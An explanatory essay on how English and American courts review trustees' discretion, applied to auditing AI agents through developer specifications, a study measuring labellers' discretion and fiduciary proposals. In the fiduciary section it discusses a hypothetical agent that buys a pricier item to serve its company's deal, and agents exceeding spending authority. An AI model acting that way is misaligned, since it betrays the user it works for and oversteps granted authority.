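# How courts review discretionary power, and what auditors of AI agents can take from it

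## What is a legal discretion, and how can a court review it without taking it over?

In law, a discretion is authority to choose among several permitted decisions. Trustees hold discretions over family money, the boards of insurance companies hold them over the bonuses on savings policies, and some contracts let one side decide what the other will get. People who dislike the result can go to court, and English judges have spent well over a century working out what they will examine. They will examine quite a lot, but they mostly refuse to make the decision again themselves.

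Auditors of AI agents (AI systems that act on someone's behalf over many steps without approval of each one) face a similar difficulty. An agent with some latitude will often do things the auditor would not have done, and many of them will be acceptable.

### A small family trust

Most of the law on this subject developed around trusts. Suppose Ruth wants to set aside £300,000 for her three grandchildren, aged four, nine and sixteen. She transfers the money to her brother and her accountant and signs a deed under which they hold it for the children. Ruth is the settlor, the person who sets up a trust and puts property into it. Her brother and the accountant are the trustees. The bank account is in their names, but they must manage the money for the benefit of the grandchildren, who are the beneficiaries. Trustees are also fiduciaries, meaning that the law requires them to act in someone else's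 interest and not their own. Nearly all of these rules belong to equity, a body of law that the English Court of Chancery developed. Equity still governs trusts and many of the remedies that a judge may grant or withhold.

Ruth must choose how much to let her trustees decide. She could set a rule, such as a third to each child at twenty-five. At the extreme, she could use what the British government's guide *Types of trust* lists as a bare trust, where the beneficiary can demand everything at eighteen (sixteen in Scotland) and the trustees have almost nothing to decide. Or she could set up a discretionary trust for her grandchildren. The Gazette's *What you need to know about discretionary trusts in wills* explains that the trustees then choose who benefits, when, and how much each person receives, which may be nothing.

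The law firm Tozers explains in *Discretionary Trusts in Wills* that people hand over this much choice because they usually make a will many years before they die and cannot tell how the family will change. In fifteen years one of Ruth's grandchildren may be seriously ill and another rich, and equal thirds would then look like a poor plan. Many of the firm's clients therefore leave the shares open and write their trustees a letter of guidance. Smith, in *Massively discretionary trusts*, describes modern trusts in which the trustees' power over who gets what effectively governs the whole structure. This style of drafting became popular offshore before it moved onshore, where the courts may be less accepting of it.

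In *The Concept of Law*, the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued more generally that rules run out because anyone who tries to regulate the future has two connected handicaps, ignorance of fact and indeterminacy of aim. Ruth cannot list every combination of illness, marriage and luck that might befall three children. Her aim is also less settled than she probably thinks. She wants to be fair and to help whoever needs it most, but she has never had to decide how much of one she would give up for the other, because no case has forced her to choose. A discretion lets someone settle that question later, when the facts are known.

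### Choosing between options and judging whether a standard is met

Hart tried to define discretion in a talk to a Harvard discussion group in November 1956. Shaw found the text in the archives half a century later, as *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* recounts, and the Harvard Law Review published it as Hart's *Discretion* (2013). Hart put discretion somewhere between whim and rule-following. A guest who takes a martini over a sherry because she likes martinis is acting on a whim, and someone who stands up for the national anthem is following a rule, so neither exercises discretion. Hart's main example, which Dajović sets out in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, is a young hostess deciding whether to put out the old silver knives, which suit the table beautifully but are heavy, not very sharp and a little pretentious. She wants the dinner to succeed, which includes both the look of the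 table and the comfort of the guests, but she has no principle for ranking the two and can't be certain how the evening will go. Hart thought "wise" and "sound" describe such a decision better than "right" and "wrong", and Ruth's trustees face a decision of the same kind.

In *The Model of Rules*, the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) objected that people use the word "discretion" for quite different situations. A sergeant ordered to take the most experienced soldiers on patrol has to use judgement, perhaps a lot, but the order contains a standard, and a sergeant who picks a raw recruit has got it wrong. A sergeant ordered to take any five soldiers has discretion in a stronger sense, because the order contains no standard for choosing among them, though the choice can still be stupid or spiteful. Dworkin used the distinction to deny that judges have strong discretion even in hard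 cases, and philosophers still argue about that. The dispute matters less for trustees, who can be given a choice openly, as Ruth's deed does.

It does matter which of the two sergeants a trustee resembles, and the courts have drawn a practical line between them. Mr Kerr, a member of the British Leyland staff pension scheme, had angina and claimed a benefit payable on permanent disability, which the scheme defined as a condition ruling out further employment of any kind. The trustee, a company, followed the scheme's insurer and rejected the claim. Lord Walker (2013), in *Futter and another v The Commissioners for Her Majesty's Revenue and Customs*, the UK Supreme Court judgment usually called *Pitt v Holt*, pointed out that this trustee had no real discretion about the benefit, because Mr Kerr either could work again or could not. A trustee may find that hard to judge, but it is a question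 of fact, and a court will step in much more readily when the trustee has failed to grasp the facts.

The wording of a rule determines which kind of power a trustee has, but it can be misleading. In a comparable case against Barclays Bank, early retirement for ill health under the pension rule "will be permitted only when" certain conditions were met. The trial judge took these words to create a wider discretion, but the Court of Appeal read them as the language of obligation and entitlement. A reviewer therefore needs to establish whether a rule grants a discretion or sets a standard before testing a decision made under it, because a decision that would be one of several permitted choices under a discretion may simply be wrong under a standard.

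### Where the court steps aside

The usual starting point for true discretions is *Gisborne v Gisborne*, which the House of Lords decided in 1877. The will gave the trustees "uncontrollable" authority, and Lord Cairns, the Lord Chancellor, said he could not think of larger words to put into a will. The trustees, not the court, were to judge how much to pay. Lord Cairns said the court did not usually give an opinion on whether trustees in that position had exercised their discretion wisely. In such a case the Court of Chancery "steps aside". Lawyers call this the non-intervention principle.

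Lord Cairns kept one exception to trustees' "uncontrollable" authority, for *mala fides*, or bad faith, but left it largely undefined. Clark recounts in *Discretionary Trusts* (2019) that the Ontario Court of Appeal had to decide in 1996 what the exception covered. The court drew on the work of Maurice Cullity, a Canadian professor who argued that bad faith must extend well beyond personal dishonesty. On his account, it includes any attempt to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for. A trustee can therefore be honest, act from what seem good motives, and still be in bad faith in the legal sense.

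In *Whishaw and Another v Stephens and Others* (1968), the House of Lords repeated that a court will not review trustees' good-faith decision to give one beneficiary some or all of the income. But in the same speech, it rejected the argument that trustees have no duties when they hold a mere power, which they may use or leave unused. The settlor gave them the power as trustees, not as private individuals, so they must act as fiduciaries when they use it.

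*Tempest v Lord Camoys* (1882) applied the principle to a trustee's refusal. One trustee wanted to put trust money towards an estate and raise the rest of the price by mortgage. The other would not agree, and the court declined to overrule the refusal. Sir George Jessel, the senior judge, stated a rule that lawyers still repeat, and Jeffery quotes it in *The limits of the non-intervention principle*. Where a settlor has given trustees a pure discretion over a power, the court does not force them to use it, "but it does prevent them from exercising it improperly". A court can go a little further when the power comes with a duty to act. If Ruth's deed required her trustees to distribute the income every year and they did not, a judge could order them to distribute it. The judge would still leave them to choose among the grandchildren, so long as they chose in good faith.

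In the modern statement of the rule, at paragraph 73 of *Pitt v Holt*, Lord Walker held that a court may normally intervene only where trustees have broken a fiduciary duty. It is not enough that their deliberations fell short of the highest possible standards, or that the court would have acted differently if the trustees had surrendered their discretion to it. Trustees can surrender their discretion by asking a judge to make an unusually difficult decision for them, and the judge then weighs the options and chooses. The court may also act without finding a breach when honest and reasonable trustees are deadlocked. Apart from these two situations, English courts take over a decision only when trustees have failed to decide at all.

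A judge reviewing a decision asks different questions from one retaking it. Say that Ruth's trustees pay £40,000 for the eldest grandchild, now nineteen, to train as a pilot. A judge retaking the decision would ask what the best use of the money was, and might well prefer to keep it for the youngest. On review, the judge examines what the trustees did and looks for a defect of a kind the law recognises. If there is none, the payment stands, however unwise the judge thinks it. The trustees could also have refused the request and passed the same review, because a discretion lets them choose between permitted decisions.

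In Mr Kerr's case, the Court of Appeal would not put its own view in place of the trustee's, even on something close to a question of fact. The trial judge had found against the trustee and declared that Mr Kerr was entitled to his pension. The Court of Appeal agreed that the trustee's rejection of the claim could not stand, because its board had never given the claim properly informed consideration. Through no fault of its own, the board had not received the necessary information. But the court cancelled the declaration and sent the claim back for the trustee to reconsider.

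### What a reviewer may still ask

After setting aside the question "would I have done this?", the judge can still ask several others. For the pilot's training, they are roughly as follows.

- Did the deed give the trustees power to make this payment, to this person, out of this fund?
- Did they use the power for the purpose Ruth gave it for, or was the real aim something else, such as getting money to the boy's father?
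- Did they deal fairly with beneficiaries whose interests compete, which need not mean equally?
- Did they find out and think about what mattered to the decision, including the tax bill and the needs of the other two children?
- Could any reasonable trustee who had considered those things have reached this result?
- What reasons or records must the trustees produce, and what may a judge infer if they produce very little?
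- If something did go wrong, does the payment fail automatically or only when a court sets it aside, and who decides the second time?

The question about the reasonable trustee comes closest to second-guessing, because a judge can only answer it by looking at the result. Even then, the judge asks whether the decision is outside the range of reasonable ones, and most decisions a judge dislikes are within that range.

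The auditor of an AI agent with incomplete instructions is in much the same position. Someone asks an agent to book a trip to Lisbon for under £400 with sensible flight times, and it books one of four itineraries that fit. An auditor who plans the trip afresh and picks another of the four has found a difference of taste, whereas a £450 booking would breach a standard. Hart's essay calls a discretion "avowed" when the people making the arrangement see from the outset that the matter needs one, as Ruth did, and "tacit" when they write a rule that later fails to give a single answer. Much of the discretion people leave to AI agents is presumably tacit, and they may not notice that they have left anything open.

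In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) draw on Hart and Dworkin to argue that when developers train AI models, the people or programs that label one answer as better than another must use discretion wherever the guiding principles conflict or don't settle which is better. They also note that judges build up precedent one case at a time, which leaves room for review and correction, whereas a trained model can repeat the same discretionary choice across millions of interactions as soon as it is in use. Their evidence concerns the labelling of training data rather than agents booking flights, but the worry about repetition applies to both.

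## How much discretion do AI systems exercise, and whose discretion is it?

By the time an AI agent picks one of four flights to Lisbon, many people have already influenced the choice. While the developer was training the underlying model, paid workers or other AI models labelled example answers as better or worse. The developer also wrote rules for how the model should behave. An operator, meaning a business that builds a product on the model, may have added its own instructions, and then a user typed a request with a budget and the words "sensible flight times". Each of them left some choices open. An auditor has to look for the limits of the agent's discretion in at least four places, whereas Ruth's trustees could find the limits of their power in one deed.

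The labels get the least scrutiny. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a labeller sees a request with two possible answers and chooses the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Labellers usually give no reasons for their choices. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that, for one well-known set of labels, it largely let its workers use their own intuitions about what "helpfulness" and "harmfulness" meant.

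### What the developers' rules leave open

The most open grant of discretion is in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. It accepts that this makes the model's conduct somewhat less predictable and transparent, and harder to evaluate, all of which an auditor would object to. It thinks clear rules make sense where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that rigid rules now cover only the "hard constraints", a set of absolute prohibitions.

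Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of separate principles. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic dropped that format because a model needs to understand why its developer wants something if it is to generalise to new situations. The letters of guidance that settlors write to their trustees do a similar job. But Anthropic also uses the constitution to generate training data, so unlike a settlor's letter, it shapes the decision-maker as well as advising it.

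*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* reports the legal scholar's finding that the constitution relies mostly on broad standards (tests like "reasonable care") rather than precise rules (like a speed limit). Shany says this choice has implications well beyond drafting style. It also affects what a reviewer may do. A model applying a broad standard is often in the position of Dworkin's sergeant, who is ordered to take the most experienced soldiers and must use judgment to pick them, but can pick the wrong ones.

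OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has the model follow a "chain of command", and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give the order of authority: Root, System, Developer, User, Guideline. Root rules are the parts of the Spec that nobody can override in any conversation, and "developer" here means the operator, the outside business that builds on the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the letter and the spirit of the higher one. This resolves many conflicts, but it doesn't help with the traveller whose budget conflicts with their preferred flight times, because both instructions came from the same person at the same level.

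OpenAI expects agents to fill gaps of that kind themselves while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. Since September 2025 the Spec has compared the agent to a consultant working under a scope of work, who may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The agent should prefer reversible steps and disclose irreversible ones. Much depends on what counts as implicit agreement. A user who asks for a flight has implicitly agreed to pay a fare, but has much less clearly agreed to a non-refundable one.

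These documents describe how a developer intends a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that its production models did not yet fully reflect it. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents a set of tests for how closely the company's models follow the Spec. OpenAI also updated the Spec in September, October and December 2025 and again in August 2026, so an auditor needs the version that applied on the day of the decision.

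Microsoft's draft code of conduct is the newest of the three. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that it is 37 pages long and should guide the company's models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts in an interview for Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). The company has asked for comments, so the wording may change. The most important provisions for discretion rank human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task, and require a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026).

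Suppose the only flight under £400 requires a step that a rule forbids. Under Microsoft's draft, the agent should come back without a booking. Under OpenAI's approach, much depends on who made the rule and whether they outrank the user. Anthropic's approach probably leaves more room to consider the rule's purpose, unless the rule is a hard constraint. All three companies have thought hard about clashes between a rule and a request, but an agent couldn't work out from any of their documents which of four permitted itineraries to book. A user who delegates the booking presumably doesn't want to be asked.

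### Measuring the room that principles leave

The published rules show where developers mean to allow discretion. In February 2025, Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much discretion there is when several principles apply at once, and how labellers use it.

The method starts with a request and two candidate answers. For each principle on a list, a judge records 1 if the first answer fits the principle better, −1 if the second does, and 0 if neither does. The scores then place each pair of answers in one of these classes.

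- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and no principle favours the other. In an emergency, "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number" on being helpful, and nothing counts against it.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles point in opposite directions. "Take an aspirin" is more helpful, while "See a doctor" does better on referring people to experts.
- **Indifference:** every principle scores 0.

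When the principles agree on an answer (consensus), the labeller has no discretion. When they conflict, the labeller has to decide which principle should give way. When they favour neither answer (indifference), the labeller is like someone ordered to take any five soldiers. Either answer is acceptable, and the principles cannot explain the choice.

The next step brings in the labeller's own preference, scored in the same way. Multiply it by a principle's score, and the result is 1 if the two agree, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if either is neutral. The authors call a labeller's discretion arbitrary when it goes against a consensus, and they measure how often that happens. For a labeller *a* and principles *c*:

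$$\mathrm{DA}(a)=\Pr\left(\mathrm{Pref}_a\times\mathrm{Pref}_c=-1\ \text{for some } c\ \middle|\ \text{consensus},\ \mathrm{Pref}_a\neq 0\right)$$

The part after the vertical bar limits the count to pairs where the principles agree and the labeller has a preference. A score of 0.2 therefore means the labeller went against the principles in a fifth of those pairs, which may be a much smaller share of all pairs.

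A second formula shows which principle wins when two of them, *c* and *c′*, conflict:

$$\mathrm{PS}_{c>c'}(a)=\Pr\left(\mathrm{Pref}_a\times\mathrm{Pref}_c=1\ \middle|\ \mathrm{Pref}_c\times\mathrm{Pref}_{c'}=-1,\ \mathrm{Pref}_a\neq 0\right)$$

If helpfulness and referral to experts conflict in 200 pairs and a labeller sides with helpfulness in 140 of them, helpfulness scores 0.7 against referral, and referral scores 0.3 against helpfulness. A principle that scores 1 against every other is absolute for that labeller. The results of all these conflicts are then used to calculate a single weight for each principle, much as chess ratings are calculated from the results of games. When two weights differ by one point, the principle with the higher weight is predicted to win about 73% of the time.

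The paper applied this to two public collections of human labels, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Neither came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the paper used 21 from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer fitted each principle better.

Principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs, a figure that depends partly on the list of principles. Adding principles tends to reduce indifference but probably creates more conflict, while narrowing them reduces conflict but may leave more pairs that no principle covers. A developer who redrafts the principles can change where discretion arises but is unlikely to eliminate it, which is roughly what Hart would have predicted.

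The table gives the share of consensus cases in which each labeller chose the answer the principles disfavoured. The labellers include language models, which chose between the same pairs of answers.

| Labeller | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (general preference) | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward models that the authors fine-tuned | 21.8–22.9% | 13.1–13.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, fine-tuned | 67.3% | 50.3% |
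| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 9.1% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o's very high score measures little beyond consistency because, as the authors point out, the model was agreeing with its own earlier judgements. GPT-4o also decided which pairs counted as a consensus, so some of the disagreement in the other rows may be GPT-4o's mistake.

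The human figures also need care because the labellers never saw the 21 principles. Someone who went against all of them may have had a good reason that was not on the list, and a court would not find a trustee in breach for ignoring a term that was never in the deed. "Arbitrary" is therefore a strong word for what the formula measures. Still, 28.9% is high for cases in which every relevant principle supported the same choice, and most of the 21 cover things like avoiding racism or cruelty, which few labellers would reject outright.

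The HH-RLHF labellers treated no principle as absolute. When principles conflicted, they mostly favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They usually put other principles ahead of helpfulness, obedience and protecting free speech. This pattern is unsurprising in data about harmlessness.

The models did not reliably learn the weights that people gave to different principles. The study compared rankings by the share of pairs of principles that two labellers put in opposite order. On the HH-RLHF data, the reward models fine-tuned for the study reversed 14% to 21% of the pairs in the human ranking. The language models then trained with those reward models reversed 71% for Llama-3 and 44% for Mistral. Before that training, they had reversed 69% and 39%, so the training brought them no closer to the human labellers. A developer could approve every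 label and still end up with a model that weighs principles differently.

All of these models are now old. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and the table is not a reliable guide to what a current agent will do. The method is still useful. An auditor could replace the 21 principles with the considerations in a user's request, such as price, journey time and luggage, and see which one the agent favors over a few hundred bookings. If it picks the cheaper flight over the better-timed one in 95% of conflicts, it has in effect adopted a policy that its user may never have chosen. Someone other than the agent under audit would have to do the judging.

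### Who should answer for the choice?

An agent's policy may also serve someone other than its user, such as the company behind it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company has a deal with that seller. Both prices are within the budget, so an auditor who checked only whether the agent followed instructions would approve the purchase. Agency law allows a human agent to fill gaps in instructions but requires loyalty in doing so, and a human agent who made this purchase would have breached that duty.

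That is a reason to put the duty on the company. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that the developer is the fiduciary because it chose every feature of the assistant and can revise any of them. OpenAI's release notes give examples of such changes. In January 2026 the company unintentionally lowered the "extended" thinking time of one model, then restored it in early February. In March it retired the GPT-5.1 models and automatically moved existing conversations to newer ones. A user could have given identical instructions before and after either change and received different work.

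On Lange's account, a developer with power over a user's interests is the user's fiduciary only if it has also undertaken to act in those interests and the user reasonably relies on that undertaking. Power alone is not enough, since employers have plenty of power over their employees' interests without being their fiduciaries. A company that designs an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for its user gives this undertaking through the design, regardless of its terms of service. The undertaking is stronger when the assistant is for companionship or sensitive advice, when it invites people to disclose a lot, and when the company expects them to use it for months.

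Four duties follow. Loyalty means the developer must not put its own interests, such as keeping people online, ahead of the user's. Care means it must use competent judgement, which includes finding out about harms that it could detect and the user could not, such as a slow drift over months of conversation. Candour means it must disclose important facts, including later changes to the system. Good faith limits the reasons for which it may change the system.

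In Lange's example of bad faith, a developer decides that people would be better off with an assistant that pushes back more often. It expects the change to reduce engagement, but announces it, explains it and goes ahead. The developer has no commercial conflict, has overlooked no harm and has hidden nothing. Lange still finds a breach, because users signed up for an assistant and never authorised the developer to impose its own view of what is good for them. Lange compares the developer to a trustee who invests competently and in the beneficiary's financial interest, but out of ideological commitment.

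Developers might reply that they cannot avoid holding some view of users' good, since every default setting reflects one. Lange answers by separating the first design, where the developer has wide latitude, from later revisions that people did not sign up for. Changes to comply with the law, prevent abuse or protect children are also acceptable, if that is the real reason for them. An auditor would therefore need records of why the developer changed a model, and Lange wants developers to keep them.

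Lange's account covers systems that a company hosts and people use over a long period, but not necessarily models that users run on their own machines. It would probably cover a general assistant that has stored a year of someone's preferences, but is unlikely to cover an agent used once to book a trip. Companies that share control of a system also share the duties, so an operator could owe some of them too. Lange leaves aside conflicts between users whose interests the developer cannot serve at once. Trustees constantly face this problem, and trust law may be most useful on this question.

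Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that a conversational agent that behaves like an adviser should itself be held to a fiduciary's standards, as a lawyer or doctor is. It should act in the user's best interest, protect private information and disclose conflicts. If a platform had taken money from payday lenders, its agent would have to disclose this before advising anyone on a small-business loan. Erickson accepts, however, that the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the agent rather than on the agent itself.

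The two positions are closer than they first appear. As Riedl and Desai observe, human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, but software cannot. A fiduciary duty addressed to an AI agent therefore works as a design specification, and a person or company has to answer for the agent's failure to meet it. An auditor can still test the agent's decisions for loyalty. In the $450 purchase, an auditor might find the pattern in the transaction record, but only the company could explain it.

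Fiduciary law is one of several bodies of legal thought that people have applied to AI. Noam Kolt analyses AI agents through the law and economics of agency, whose standard problems are agents who know more than their principals, unclear authority and divided loyalty. Cullen O'Keefe has argued for "law-following" AI agents, which would refuse to break the law even on their principal's orders. Nicholas Caputo compares alignment with jurisprudence, because judges and developers both have to turn abstract principles into consistent decisions. The choice among four lawful flights within budget is closest to Caputo's problem. O'Keefe's proposal would not rule out any of the flights, and Kolt's concerns would matter mainly if the agent had a reason to favour one airline.

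The fiduciary proposals resemble one from 2016, when the American law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating digital service providers as "information fiduciaries" towards their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen published a sceptical reply in 2019. Lange summarises the objections to such schemes as structural conflict, the difficulty of enforcement at scale, and the risk that the fiduciary label would pre-empt stronger intervention.

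The conflict is structural because a company that earns its money from attention has a reason to act against its users in almost everything it designs. Its directors also owe duties to shareholders, but they must already keep the company within the law, and a legal duty to users would be part of that law. The business model is a harder problem, and Lange largely concedes it. Commercial assistants whose training is influenced by retention or revenue metrics have a conflict of loyalty, even if no user is harmed. The developer must eliminate the conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise it, for example by separating the team responsible for engagement from the team that designs how the assistant treats people. If that also fails, it must stop the activity. Lange adds that current methods struggle to separate engagement from what the developer trains the model to do, so a developer may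 well have to stop.

It is much less clear who would make a company take that step. Lange's measures operate inside the developer's organisation and are not legal remedies, so the objection about enforcement mostly stands. Erickson answers a similar worry about feasibility by arguing that law firms and medical practices could also have called their duties unworkable, yet they manage to meet them. That is partly fair, but a law firm knows its clients by name, while a chatbot company may have many millions of users who cannot see how it trained the model.

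Lange addresses the risk to stronger intervention by narrowing the proposal. Balkin's covered digital platforms generally, whereas Lange's covers only long-term use of assistants and is meant to sit alongside regulation and competition policy. Lange also warns that developers could take measures that fall short of the restructuring loyalty requires and still claim to have complied, leaving the underlying conflict unchanged.

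## Was the decision within the power, and made for its purpose?

Suppose Ruth's deed lets her trustees pay money to "any of my grandchildren". If they pay £40,000 to a neighbour, they have gone beyond the power, and a judge can see that from the deed and the bank statement alone. Now suppose they pay it to the eldest grandchild, who has agreed beforehand to hand it to his father. The payment fits the wording, but Ruth gave the trustees this power to help her grandchildren, and they have used it to help his father.

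Paying the neighbour is an excess of power. The arrangement with the grandson uses the power for an improper purpose, which lawyers used to call "fraud on a power". In *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc*, Lord Sumption (2015) described this as an abuse of power, in which someone does a permitted act for a wrong reason. A reviewer checks for excess first, because the question of purpose arises only if the act is within the power's wording.

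The standard test for improper purpose comes from *Vatcher v Paull* (1915), a decision of the Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories. Lord Parker said that a power is used improperly if the purpose is "beyond the scope of or not justified by the instrument creating the power", even if the conduct is not dishonest or immoral. *Fraud on a Power* (Lord Sales, 2019) recounts his typical case, in which the holder of the power wants to benefit himself or someone else the power does not cover. An Edwardian father did this when he used a power to give trust money to one of his children, under a secret arrangement to get the proceeds back.

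### The Wang family's two trusts

In the leading modern case, nothing was kept secret and, on the facts the court assumed, nobody acted dishonestly. The brothers YC and YT Wang, who built Formosa Plastics into one of Taiwan's largest business groups, had two trusts set up in Bermuda on the same day in May 2001. The much larger one, misleadingly named the Wang Family Trust, served charitable and business purposes and could not benefit the family. The smaller one, the Global Resource Trust, was for the brothers' children and later descendants. It soon held company shares worth about $90 million.

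Clause 8 of the smaller trust's deed let its trustee add or remove "any person or class or description of persons" as a beneficiary. Another clause made the trustee's discretions "absolute and unfettered". In September 2005 the trustee added the trustee of the Wang Family Trust as a beneficiary, removed all of the brothers' descendants and transferred the whole fund to that new beneficiary. YC Wang's eldest son sued in 2018. By the time the case reached Bermuda's Court of Appeal, the shares were worth about $560 million.

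The brothers had decided to keep their large personal shareholdings, so their children would inherit a fortune anyway and would need no further incentive to care about the company. The brothers therefore saw no more need for a family trust. The trustee's directors considered this reasoning and agreed, although four of the five were the brothers' own children.

In *Grand View Private Trust Co Ltd and another v Wen-Young Wong* (2022), Lord Richards, giving the Privy Council's judgment, first considered whether the trustee had exceeded its power. The deed defined "person" to include anyone acting as a fiduciary, so clause 8 permitted the trustee to add another trustee. The transfer would have been valid if that had been the only test.

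He then compared the purpose for which the trustee had used the power with the purpose for which the brothers had given it. The trustee's purpose was a question of fact about what its directors had in mind, and nobody disputed that they meant to replace the family with the other trust and close the family's trust down. The court worked out the brothers' purpose by reading the deed in its context on the day it was made. The trustee argued that such wide words showed a wide purpose, which was to let it do whatever it thought the brothers would have wanted over the trust's hundred-year life. Lord Richards found good evidence of a narrower purpose.

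- The deed named only the brothers' descendants, both as the people the trustee could pay and as those who would share whatever was left at the end.
- The trustee was to agree its fees with the adult beneficiaries, which makes little sense if there might be none.
- On the same day, the brothers had put most of the shares they were dividing into a trust that could not benefit the family, and neither deed suggested any link between the two.
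- The wide wording had an ordinary explanation. The trustee might need to add a widow, a stepchild or a charity to which a beneficiary owed a moral obligation, or to remove someone whose inclusion caused a tax problem.

He concluded that the power existed to further the interests of one or more of the beneficiaries. The trustee had instead removed them all in favour of a trust that could never benefit them.

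The family's lawyers had asked for firmer rules, one that trustees may never destroy the "substratum", or basic character, of a trust, and another that they must always act for the existing beneficiaries unless the deed expressly provides otherwise. Lord Richards rejected both, because some settlors who grant a power to add and remove beneficiaries do intend it to allow fundamental change. A different deed might have permitted the same transfer.

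The court also limited the evidence of purpose to the deed itself, documents that objectively showed its context, such as the deed of the other trust, and any letter of wishes from about the same time that the settlor meant trustees to read with the deed. The brothers had written no such letter. Trustees may consider a settlor's later wishes when they choose among proper uses of a power, but those wishes cannot change what the power is for. The result was hard on the trustee, since the brothers supported the transfer in 2005. But the beneficiaries had acquired rights under the deed in 2001, and those rights would be worth little if the settlors could redefine them later.

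The trustee also relied on a memorandum that the brothers had signed in April 2001, when the plans were nearly final. It stated that the family trust's assets "may be used for any purpose". The family's side did not object to the court considering the memorandum, but it did not help the trustee, because the next sentence stated the plan to benefit the brothers' children.

### Honest fiduciaries and "absolute" discretion

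Good faith is no defence because the rule is about the limits of the power, and a trustee's sincerity does not widen them. The Wang descendants would have lost as much whether or not the trustee was honest. A well-meaning trustee has a good deal of latitude, but only to choose among proper uses of the power.

In *Eclairs*, the directors of a company called JKX suspected that two shareholders with 39% of the shares were trying to take control cheaply. The company's constitution let the board suspend the votes of shareholders who failed to answer questions about who had interests in their shares. The board had reasonable grounds to believe the two shareholders' answers were false, and it suspended their votes shortly before a general meeting. The trial judge found that most of the directors wanted to get the board's resolutions passed and honestly thought this would be good for the company.

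The UK Supreme Court held that the suspension was improper. Lord Sumption described three purposes for the power: to make shareholders answer, to protect the company from having to decide without the information, and to penalise those who withheld it. Influencing the meeting could be a side effect of using the power but not its aim. The Court of Appeal had thought it unrealistic to expect directors to observe this distinction during a takeover fight. Lord Sumption thought the rule was probably most valuable there, because directors who are sure they are right find it hardest to resist using their powers against their opponents.

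American law also limits even broad trustee discretion, through section 814(a) of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that states can adopt and adapt. The Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes' *Discretionary powers* requires trustees with "absolute," "sole" or "uncontrolled" discretion to act in good faith and in line with the trust's terms and purposes and the beneficiaries' interests. The Massachusetts General Court's *Discretionary powers; tax savings* has almost the same wording, so in both states trustees must do more than act honestly.

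Other states have changed the text. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Discretionary powers*, trustees do not abuse their discretion if they exercise it honestly and "with a proper motive", follow the trust's terms and purposes, and consider the beneficiaries' interests. Colorado has a separate provision for unlimited discretion. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Discretionary powers* (2023) covers fewer trusts because it applies the rule only to discretion "under an ascertainable standard", meaning a test that a court can apply, such as the cost of someone's education.

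English judges reach a similar result by interpretation. Lord Richards treated "absolute and unfettered" as describing the trustee's freedom when using a power, not the power's purpose. The insurer Equitable Life relied on comparable words about its bonuses and lost in the House of Lords in 2000.

### What may an AI agent do without asking?

For human agents, the law treats excess of power as a question of authority. Actual authority is what the principal (the person the agent acts for) has indicated that the agent may do. It includes implied authority, which covers what the agent reasonably understands to be necessary for the task. Riedl and Desai describe a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. and will pay up to $100. A courier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. If the post has been unreliable lately, an agent who chooses the courier is probably within its authority.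 An agent who pays $150 exceeds its authority, and a human agent might have to cover the $50 above the limit.

Implied authority also depends on circumstances. Someone who sends an AI agent to buy groceries, including eggs, probably wants it to get the best available price. Riedl and Desai point out that if bird flu has just raised the price of eggs, the agent must weigh the extra cost against coming back without a staple food, and the correct choice is no longer obvious. They cite a real shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, including taxes and fees. Whether that agent exceeded its authority depends on what it could reasonably have understood from its instructions and what it had learned about prices.

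SovereignNegotiation-Bench (Liu, 2026, *Faithful Delegates?*) avoids some of this uncertainty by writing the agent's authority down. In this test, an AI agent negotiates for a simulated principal over something like a refund, a medical bill or a used bicycle. The agent is told which offers it may accept on its own, which it must ask about first, and the limit it must never exceed. It is also told private facts about the principal and may hold documents that it needs permission to share. It has ten turns, and in each it sends a message and chooses an action such as proposing a price, accepting, sharing a document or asking the principal.

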